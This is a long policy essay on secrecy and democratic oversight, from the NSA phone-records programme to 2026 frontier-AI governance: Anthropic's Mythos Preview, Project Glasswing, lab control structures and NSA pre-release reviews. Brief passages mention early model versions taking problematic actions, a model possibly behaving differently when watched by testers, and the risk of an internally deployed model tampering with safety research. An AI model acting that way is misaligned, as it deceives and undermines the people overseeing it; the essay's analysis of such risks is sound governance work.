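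Members of the intelligence and judiciary committees knew about the programme. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the executive branch prepared classified papers about the programme for other members. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the paper on to the rest of the House, though it offered briefings. Many legislators therefore voted to renew the law without knowing how the court had interpreted it, although some of them could have found out by attending the briefings.

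Those who did know couldn't tell the public. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false but couldn't correct it without revealing classified information.

That June the Guardian published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. It required Verizon to hand over its records on an "ongoing, daily basis" (quoted in Glennon 2014, *National Security and Double Government*) and forbade the company to reveal this. In July the House rejected an attempt to cut off the programme's funding by only 12 votes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had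 made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme.

An expiry date in the law also helped. Section 215 would lapse on 1 June 2015 unless Congress renewed it, so the programme's opponents only had to prevent a majority for renewal. Congress compromised on the USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on 2 June. It left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court order for those linked to a specific person, account or device. The secret court could now appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government on important questions, and officials had to release the court's significant opinions, at least in redacted or summary form.

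The NSA's bulk collection of call records under Section 215 stopped in November 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act, which ended it, also required annual statistics. These showed that the NSA still received over 151 million call records in 2016 from orders covering about 40 targets. The agency suspended this narrower programme after technical problems gave it records it had no right to, and the programme's legal authority lapsed in 2020. Congress had therefore regained effective control of the programme, and outsiders could check the published figures. Other surveillance continued under different laws, and Congress probably would not have acted in 2015 without Snowden's leaks.

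### Is there a "double government"?

Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, thinks such cases reflect a lasting feature of American government. He borrows from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian writer who argued that Britain's grand institutions, such as the monarchy, kept the public's loyalty while less visible ones governed. Glennon argues that the public believes the "Madisonian" institutions (Congress, the courts and the presidency) are in charge, but a "Trumanite" network of security officials makes most security policy. He names the network after President Truman, who signed the National Security Act of 1947. Clifford Bob, in a review of Glennon's book, puts the network's size at several hundred people. In Tufts Now's *Shadow Government* (2014), Glennon says the network has no leader or formal structure. He attributes its power to the incentives facing everyone involved, so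 his theory doesn't require a conspiracy.

Glennon's main evidence is that security policy changed little when Barack Obama, who had criticised George W. Bush's policies, succeeded him. Obama ended torture but kept the Guantánamo prison open, continued broad NSA surveillance and greatly increased drone strikes in Pakistan. Glennon concludes that judicial review is "negligible", congressional oversight "dysfunctional" and presidential control "nominal".

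Reason's *National Security State* contrasts Glennon's explanation with a simpler one from Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who worked in the Bush administration. Goldsmith suggests that presidents may choose similar policies because they face similar threats. Policy continuity fits both explanations, so cases in which a president and the agencies want different things are better evidence. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls Glennon's theory "only partly correct" and points out that the White House led policy on Iran, Israel and Cuba. It also notes that Congress gave the agencies some of their responsibilities by statute.

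The three histories support a weaker version of Glennon's thesis. Officials kept most legislators ignorant of the bomb and the bulk collection of phone records, and the elected institutions approved both. But after the public learned of each, Congress rejected the War Department's plan for atomic energy in 1946 and ended bulk phone collection in 2015, which would be hard to explain if its authority were only for show. Glennon allowed for this, since he thought a better-informed and more engaged electorate could restore accountability.

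### How frontier AI differs

The Manhattan Project ran on public money, so Congress could have stopped it by refusing to fund it. Private firms built frontier AI with money from investors and customers, so Congress can't stop them by cutting a budget and would have to pass a law that restricts or taxes them. An expiry date like the one in Section 215 of the Patriot Act wouldn't help much either, because the labs don't need a special legal power to train or sell a model and can carry on if Congress does nothing.

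Privately owned technology is still subject to the law. In 1946, Congress made the government the owner of all fissionable material and extended the "restricted data" secrecy rules to private inventions. But there was hardly any nuclear industry to object, and the government already ran the main plants. AI companies, by contrast, own their models and employ most of the people who understand them. A security agency that wants to know what a new model can do usually has to get access from its developer.

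Cryptography is in some ways the closest of the three cases, because frontier AI also has a mass market. Customers may resist limits on products they rely on, and foreign suppliers can offer substitutes, as they did for encryption. The comparison is weaker for training, because a cryptographer could make a breakthrough with little equipment, while a frontier model requires data centres with vast numbers of chips. A government can find those data centres much more easily than it could find every mathematician with a new code, but this advantage may disappear once someone publishes the model's weights.

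## Which decisions do frontier labs make on their own?

In the United States, a frontier lab decides nearly everything about a model before its release: how much computing power to spend on it, how it should behave, which staff may use it, how much risk is acceptable and who gets it first. Outsiders usually hear about these decisions after the lab has made them.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, is a well-documented example. Anthropic made the model widely available to its staff on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced the model and its decision not to put it on general sale.

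### From training run to release

| Decision | Who made it for Mythos Preview | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Executives | Company-wide totals, in October |
| Intended behaviour | Anthropic's staff | Claude's "constitution", a published document |
| Use inside the company | Anthropic, after a 24-hour review | No official account until 7 April |
| Level of risk | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Test results and conclusions, on 7 April |
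| Early access | Anthropic | The main partners' names, on 7 April |
| General release | Anthropic | The decision to withhold it, on 7 April |

Of the decisions labs make on their own, outsiders know least about how they allocate computing power. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total doesn't show how much went into Mythos Preview, or how Anthropic divides its chips between training new models and serving customers.

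Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, and it tests how closely each model follows it. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Neither document needed approval from a legislature or regulator. They also don't fully show what a lab can do with its own model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company also had a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which it used for some tests.

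Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, but Anthropic later reported that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions, and that it had found weaknesses in its safety processes after it began using the model.

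Anthropic judges how dangerous its models are under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework. It wrote the policy itself (Anthropic, 2023) and had revised it seven times by May 2026. Specialists test a model and write up their findings, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The company's board and the trust that elects most of its directors must approve some decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these include going ahead with a model partly on the basis of its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists.

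One of the policy's thresholds concerned models that could "significantly help" expert teams to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic conceded in April that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such teams more productive. It decided that the model was below the threshold it had meant to set, and said it would probably change the wording, which it did on 26 May. Anthropic therefore wrote the threshold, decided whether its own model crossed it, and then rewrote it. The change may well have been sensible, since the old wording covered models that few people would consider so dangerous.

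An outside regulator would also have found the judgment difficult. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they no longer gave much information. Anthropic had to rely more on trends in performance and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective". In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the lab is more likely than the legislature to know what its options would bring, but it may be less likely to know than its expertise would suggest.

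### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the skills that help defenders repair software would also help attackers break into it. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

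Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the company to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card. Other executives could have put the same model on sale without violating it.

Instead, Anthropic started a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives only broad criteria for the choice: the partners' systems make up a very large share of what attackers could target worldwide, and the other organisations build or maintain critical software. The announcement contains no scoring method and no way for an excluded organisation to appeal.

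All eleven partners have their headquarters in the United States. By November 2026, at least five of them (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Broadcom) or their parent companies also owned shares in Anthropic. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because these companies run or supply much of the world's computing and would belong on any sensible list. But a public agency that gave companies such an advantage would normally need rules on conflicts of interest.

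Some governments knew about the model before the public did. Anthropic gave it to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined its abilities in hacking, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, and the risk that people could lose control of it. Anthropic also described "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence. It didn't say in the announcement when those talks began or what the officials advised.

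Anthropic decided which banks, device makers and software projects would get a head start on repairing their systems and which would have to wait for someone else's patch. Governments usually make this kind of choice, as when they ration a vaccine, so one can fairly object that a company was acting as a government. Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself.

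The alternatives don't look better, however. A general release would have given attackers the model before anyone had fixed the flaws, and no law gave an agency the job of choosing recipients. Deleting the model would have left the flaws for the next lab, or a hostile government, to find. Anthropic also let outsiders check part of its conduct. It reported flaws to the software's maintainers, and for many of the flaws that were still unfixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a sort of digital fingerprint they can later use to confirm what the company knew in April.

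The objection therefore has more force against the arrangement than against Anthropic's choice. Nobody outside the company had a clear procedure for overruling the list or taking it over. Anthropic seemed to accept some of this, since it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be best placed to do such work in the medium term. In October, six months later, it expanded a separate programme into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them, but security teams still applied to Anthropic for access.

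### The hidden frontier

For six weeks, Mythos Preview was part of what Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya call the hidden frontier, the models inside labs that are well ahead of anything the public can use. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics contest but would not be available to the public for months.

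Labs have good reasons to keep a model internal for a while, such as finishing safety tests. They also have a commercial reason, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a lab if its competitors can't buy it. Delaney and Acharya expected this incentive to grow as models improved.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks when the company put Claude Fable 5, the next model in the same line, on general sale on 9 June. That is longer than the roughly ten weeks that Anthropic and OpenAI averaged between releases. But labs need revenue and are still selling very strong models, so the argument's most pessimistic prediction, that the best systems would never reach customers, hasn't come true so far.

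In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, suggested that labs might run internal models with fewer safety constraints than public ones and might find some problems only after something had failed. Apollo admitted this was speculative because outsiders had so little information.

Anthropic's later documents support part of Apollo's suspicion. If the 24-hour review in February 2026 was the company's first, its staff had received earlier models without one. A day is also a short time to review a model that Anthropic considered a larger advance than most. But Anthropic did hold the review and published an account of its mistakes, which is more than Apollo could have counted on a year earlier.

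*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three ways in which labs' internal use of a model can differ from public use: labs may configure the model differently, give it privileged access to their systems, and use it for higher-stakes work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks that a model carries out with some independence. In its risk update for the model, Anthropic considered whether a model used this way could tamper with the company's work, for example by altering the results of safety research. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

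A lab can also lose control of a hidden model through theft. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop the most sophisticated attackers, including states. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI labs, the fifth being strong enough to resist the world's best attackers. In 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with the second level. If a foreign state stole an unreleased model, the lab and its government would both lose control of it, and the public might not know it existed.

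In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain that California, New York and the European Union have begun to ask labs for reports on the risks of using models internally. The paper recommends that a lab write a report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and send the details about insider threats to regulators in confidence. These reports would help governments learn about risky internal use but would do less to help them stop it, since a lab could already be using the model when the report arrived.

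The labs would still write these reports themselves. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk update, though it promised to ask reviewers, including some from outside the company, whether the redactions were appropriate.

Delaney and Acharya suggested in 2025 that society could use the delay between internal and public use of a model as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools. Project Glasswing came close to this. The delay is therefore partly a benefit, and forcing labs to release models sooner would be a poor way to make them more accountable. Telling officials about the models sooner would address the problem more directly.

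### Who chooses the people in charge?

The people who elect a lab's board can usually get its executives removed.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions in return for not objecting. Delaware News (2025) reported that the foundation would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors and could also remove them. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), this control lasts as long as the foundation holds a special class of stock. The foundation could therefore sell its ordinary 26% stake and keep control of the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

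Critics of OpenAI's restructuring won some of what they wanted. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions, including the foundation's right to halt a model's release. In a later update, Not For Private Gain (2026) says the most important concession requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

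These formal powers are strong. But *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. One of the other two was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a member. To stop a release that the company's board supported, the foundation's directors would have to overrule a board on which most of them sit.

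The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI had been a charity. They used it to influence how a frontier lab is run, and they needed no new AI law to do so. They have no similar leverage over a company that was never a charity.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but public shareholders do not control who sits on its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The trust can have up to five trustees, and existing trustees appoint new ones. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The company's seven co-founders jointly own one share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect the other three directors.

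Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9%. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree, the founders' share follows the ordinary shareholders' vote. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days.

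The trust has less power than its majority on the board might suggest. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. However, on 29 April 2026, three weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic made regular briefings for the trust a formal requirement and let it request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

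Founders have more direct control at the other large American developers. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Elon Musk has a large voting majority at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026.

These four men, OpenAI's 11 foundation directors, and Anthropic's seven founders and four serving trustees total 26 people. Between them, they can choose most or all of the directors at five of the leading AI companies. They don't act together, and several are fierce rivals. But anyone who wants to change how a lab behaves, such as a president, a foreign government or a campaign group, has only a few people to persuade.

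### What limits the labs?

Investors have few votes at Anthropic, but the company needs a great deal of money. In the year from October 2026, it has to pay about $70.7 billion under contracts it has already signed. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The share sale brought in around $117 billion, so Anthropic could afford to delay a launch or two. To pay the rest of the $900 billion, it will need to keep releasing products that customers want. This need for revenue makes it expensive to hold a model back for long, but does little to stop a lab from releasing one too early unless investors expect an accident or a lawsuit.

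Anthropic's suppliers have a different sort of influence, which may come more from their contracts than from their stock. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, in shares that generally carry no votes. Broadcom supplies computing equipment and has offered to lend Anthropic money to help pay the rent on it. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Suppliers also have rights if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent.

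Zinner cautions that such rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A chip or cloud company could slow a lab sooner than most new laws would by cutting it off, but the company would lose an enormous customer. Google's position is particularly awkward, because it supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it.

A lab can find it harder to replace its staff than its funding. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the staff's threat left it with almost no power to enforce its decision.

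Employees can also push for caution. Anthropic has a policy that protects staff who report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2026 it added a way for them to ask informally about possible violations. But OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to restore an executive, not to slow down a model. And many employees own shares that lose value if their company falls behind its competitors.

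Customers who leave a lab mostly do so because its products are weak. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because people disliked several of its Opus models. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months. A customer who objects to how a lab makes decisions can switch to another, but a small group controls that one too.

Competition is probably the strongest constraint on a lab that wants to be careful. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down AI development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic had warned in April that other developers would soon have models with hacking skills like those of Mythos Preview. Within months, OpenAI had one, GPT-6 Astra.

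## How did US security agencies gain a say over model releases?

The NSA got its formal role in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order lets the agency define which AI models count as dangerously good at hacking, but gives it no power to stop a release. Any further influence depends on labs agreeing to officials' requests. Officials usually make these requests in private, and much of the public evidence about them comes from unnamed sources.

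### What the order lets officials do

Trump gave the treasury secretary, the homeland security secretary and the head of the Department of War 60 days to set up the review. The head of the Department of War, the name the defence department has used since September 2025, acts through the NSA's director. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, and the signed version cut this to 30.

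Under the text in the Federal Register, a lab that takes part in everything would go through these steps:

1. While it is still developing a model, the lab asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on classified tests of hacking ability.
2. If the model qualifies, the lab gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The lab and the government together choose trusted partners, who get the model next.
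4. The lab releases the model generally when it likes.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when it launches publicly. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so a lab could follow every step and still launch months after first handing the model over.

Under the 2026 order, the NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting two White House advisers, the civilian cybersecurity agency and others in the Department of War. The Commerce Department isn't among those consulted on the threshold, though it has a general consulting role in the review. In the Clipper chip affair, the NSA had the expertise but lacked the formal authority that the order now gives it.

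Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency must build its tests whatever they do. This is true of models already on sale, which the agency can presumably test like any other customer, but it needs a lab's help to test an unreleased model. Labs have commercial reasons to cooperate, since the order directs officials to help agencies, states, rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications".

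The clause on licences prevents officials from citing that section of the order as authority for a compulsory licence, but doesn't prevent them from asking a lab to wait. If they pressed a lab to wait 60 days instead of 30, the lab couldn't enforce the order against them, because another clause denies everyone that right. It would have to rely on some other law or on political allies in Washington.

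### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on time, around 1 August, and the White House chose not to publish it. An unnamed official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The public knows a little about the contents because people briefed on White House meetings spoke to Axios. Lawyers for Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan advocacy group that is suing for the text, collected these reports in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). By these accounts:

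- The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either condition.
- It leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights.
- During the 30-day review, the lab keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs all access and restricts its own employees' use.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

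If the reports are right, the framework goes further than the order in two ways. The order concerns hacking, while a threat to national security could also include help with biological weapons. The order also does not mention limits on use by a lab's own staff. A strict version of the reported rule would give the government some say over internal deployment. It would have interrupted Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview for up to a month. Such interruptions would burden the labs, so they may have agreed only to something looser.

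Excluding open models is harder to defend. The developer controls an open model as fully as a closed one until it publishes the weights, and a review before then would be more useful than a review of a closed model because publication is irreversible. Currently, a lab can avoid review by publishing a model's weights instead of selling access to it.

On 4 August the White House went through the framework with selected companies. It has refused to name the trusted partners or say whether they include foreign governments.

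### GOLD EAGLE

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with a deadline of 2 July according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates their searches for flaws to avoid duplication, confirms that the flaws are real, and helps decide which to fix first. The Treasury must consult the NSA, among other bodies.

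GOLD EAGLE is close to the body that Anthropic suggested for work like Project Glasswing, but it is not independent of the government. It is also less open than Glasswing in one respect, because Anthropic named Glasswing's main partners on the first day, while the administration did not identify GOLD EAGLE's members, their terms or its legal basis.

Congress has unusually direct influence over the clearinghouse because companies that share information about cyber threats rely on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which expires unless Congress renews it. The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to lapse again on 30 September 2026. A senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

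In August the Senate voted to extend the act to 11 December as part of a stopgap spending bill. The House had passed a rival bill with no extension, but had put a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill. Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the act, said he would not let a renewal advance without unrelated policy changes.

The expiry date gives opponents leverage, as it did with Section 215 of the Patriot Act. But a lapse would mostly hurt the people repairing software, so it is a clumsy way to influence how the administration treats AI companies. The framework for reviewing models has no expiry date.

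### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four government bodies on 7 August, asking for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the companies taking part. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

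Protect Democracy asked the court for a deadline of 30 September, arguing that the records would be of little use once Congress, California's legislators and investors had made their decisions. Josh Becker, a California state senator, submitted a declaration in support. Two weeks later, the group narrowed its request.

On 30 October the government listed the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that officials withheld every page. One record was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, which they withheld under three exemptions. These protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged communications within the government.

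The exemption for classified information seems to conflict with what an official implied in August, that the framework was unclassified. Parts of it may be classified, or someone may have classified it later. The exemption for internal communications also looks weak, because it doesn't normally cover a finished policy or a text that officials have shared with outsiders, and officials had gone through the framework with companies. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can read the pages privately to decide whether the exemptions apply.

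The list also includes a 24 May draft of an executive order on AI security, with some discussion of legal authorities. Officials had therefore considered what the law allowed before Trump signed the final order, but their conclusions are not public.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the administration set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". That seems too strong, because officials don't need a statute to test a model that a company willingly gives them, although they would need one to make the company delay a release. The dispute is about whether a lab can refuse. The framework's text might not settle that, because a lab's fear of retaliation wouldn't appear in it.

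### The request to pause code-breaking research

By the autumn, officials were reportedly trying to influence what labs researched as well as what they released. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

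The next day, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the discoveries had alarmed the NSA and that the administration had asked the labs to pause work in this area. One fear was that China would steal the results. VandeHei, who runs Axios, added that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

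Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused cryptography research. One of the two people said Google paused in November and Anthropic as early as October. They also said the NSA had shown the companies proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might get a first look at any important finding. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. A New York Times report, summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), added that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

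These claims have very different support:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Labs found weaknesses and reported them to the government | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the record |
| Both labs are restricting their models' help with new attacks on cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the record |
| The government asked labs to pause research | Unnamed sources in several outlets |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused | Two unnamed sources; VandeHei was unsure that all did |
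| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, with no source given |

On 8 December, the NSA replied with a statement that denied "slowing down advances in technology" and described its work with the labs as a defence against foreign spies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The NSA did not immediately respond to further questions (The Straits Times, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*).

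It probably had. The outlets may have relied on some of the same people, but Altman also said publicly that the government was right to decide how labs do this research and "who sees what when". The companies' joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing it.

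The claim about rejected models is much weaker. VandeHei names no models and gives no dates. "Pulled back" might refer to the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the June export-control order against Anthropic, both of which were already public. If officials did secretly reject other models, the labs must have accepted this and kept quiet. The White House's assurance in July that companies need no permission would then have been legally correct but misleading in practice.

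Whether the pause was wise depends largely on how China would get the same results. A pause helps if China would have to steal them, because there would be fewer to steal, but it delays American labs for little benefit if Chinese researchers can find the weaknesses themselves. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That comparison is rough, because the estimates concern models in general and not their skill at cryptography. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math", so foreign companies would do the work Americans could not.

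In the 1970s the NSA had to persuade academics at many universities, whereas in 2026 it could reach the leading American labs with three conversations. This advantage will shrink as more companies build equally strong models. The clearance rule would also create a new problem because the labs employ many foreign experts. One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to see their own work.

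The executive order does not mention a pause on research. If the reports are right, the NSA gained some influence over an earlier and more important stage of AI development without a new order or law, because the labs cooperated.

Intelligence officials have also gained a larger role in AI policy. Trump chose Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, to lead his Super Intelligence Task Force. Since September, the administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, which is plausible but is an inference.

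### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, describes such a problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. The inner box is an AI system whose workings even its makers can't fully explain, and the outer box is the secrecy of the agency that uses it. Congress, the courts and the public already struggle to check what security agencies do. When an agency relies on AI, its own officials may struggle too, so even a senator with full access to the files might not learn why a system reached a particular result.

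Deeks writes mainly about agencies' own use of AI, in areas such as intelligence and military operations, but her argument also fits the review of frontier models. Suppose the NSA tests a model and raises no objection, and criminals later use it to shut down a power grid. The tests may have been poor, the model may have behaved differently when testers were watching, or officials may have seen the danger and decided the benefits were worth it. These failures call for different remedies, but the public couldn't tell which had occurred, and legislators could do so only if someone showed them the classified results.

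In one way, the review is harder to oversee than the cases Deeks has in mind. An agency that uses its own system can study it for as long as it likes, while the NSA may have a private company's model for only 30 days. The company keeps the training records and knows the model better than the NSA does. Legislators who want to understand a decision may therefore need information from both the NSA, which can't share it, and the company, which would prefer not to.

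The review is better in another way, because academics, customers and rival labs can test a released model and may find what the NSA missed. Outsiders can't test a model that the government quietly persuades a lab to withhold. If VandeHei is right that officials have rejected some models, those decisions get the least outside scrutiny.

Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest government uses of AI somewhat like covert action abroad, which the president must approve and report to the congressional intelligence committees. A similar rule for model releases could require officials to tell the committees each time they ask a lab to delay or withhold one. This would sacrifice little secrecy, though the few legislators who are briefed can end up as isolated as those who knew about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

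### Is the secrecy justified?

The NSA has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If it published its test questions, they would end up in training data and the scores would mean less. A developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Foreign agencies could learn which attack methods the NSA takes seriously, and perhaps which ones it uses.

These reasons apply much less to the seven-page framework. A description of who carries out the review, how long it can last and how a company can object would not help anyone break into a computer. Protect Democracy's lawyers point out that the order calls for classified tests but not for a classified framework. Even a threshold can be partly public. OpenAI publishes its definition of "Critical" hacking ability but keeps many details of its tests secret. Whether to name trusted partners is harder to decide,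 because spies could use the list to work out where to look for an unreleased model. But Anthropic evidently thought that risk acceptable for Glasswing.

The other main argument for the NSA's role is its skill. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to attack top models in tests and to cope with a sudden encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, and some of their best tools are highly classified. "Only" is an exaggeration for ordinary testing, because the Commerce Department's testers examined GPT-5.6, but it is probably close to the truth for code-breaking. The NSA's skill is a strong reason to let it run the tests but a weaker reason to let its director set the threshold, because that decision also depends on how much risk the public should accept and how much delay is justified.

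Companies bear some of the harm from secrecy. A lab that wasn't invited to the August meeting can't plan for a review whose terms it hasn't seen, and a hospital that isn't a trusted partner can't find out why. Outsiders also can't detect favouritism. Early access to a strong model is valuable, and an administration could give it to friendly companies or deny it to critics. No public evidence shows that officials have chosen partners this way, but any such evidence would probably be in records like the ones the government is withholding.

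The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. If it got a first look at every important discovery in cryptography, it could either have a weakness repaired or keep it secret and exploit it. In December it warned the public and urged everyone to replace the vulnerable codes. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. This counts in the agency's favour, but two companies already knew about the weaknesses and rumours were spreading online, so the NSA might not have been able to keep them secret for long.

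## Who prevailed when the US government and Anthropic disagreed?

The US government and Anthropic had two public disputes in 2026, and the government was more successful in the second. In the first, the Department of War tried to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic kept the restrictions but lost the department as a customer. In the second, in June, the Commerce Department got two new Claude models taken off the market within hours.

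### The terms in dispute

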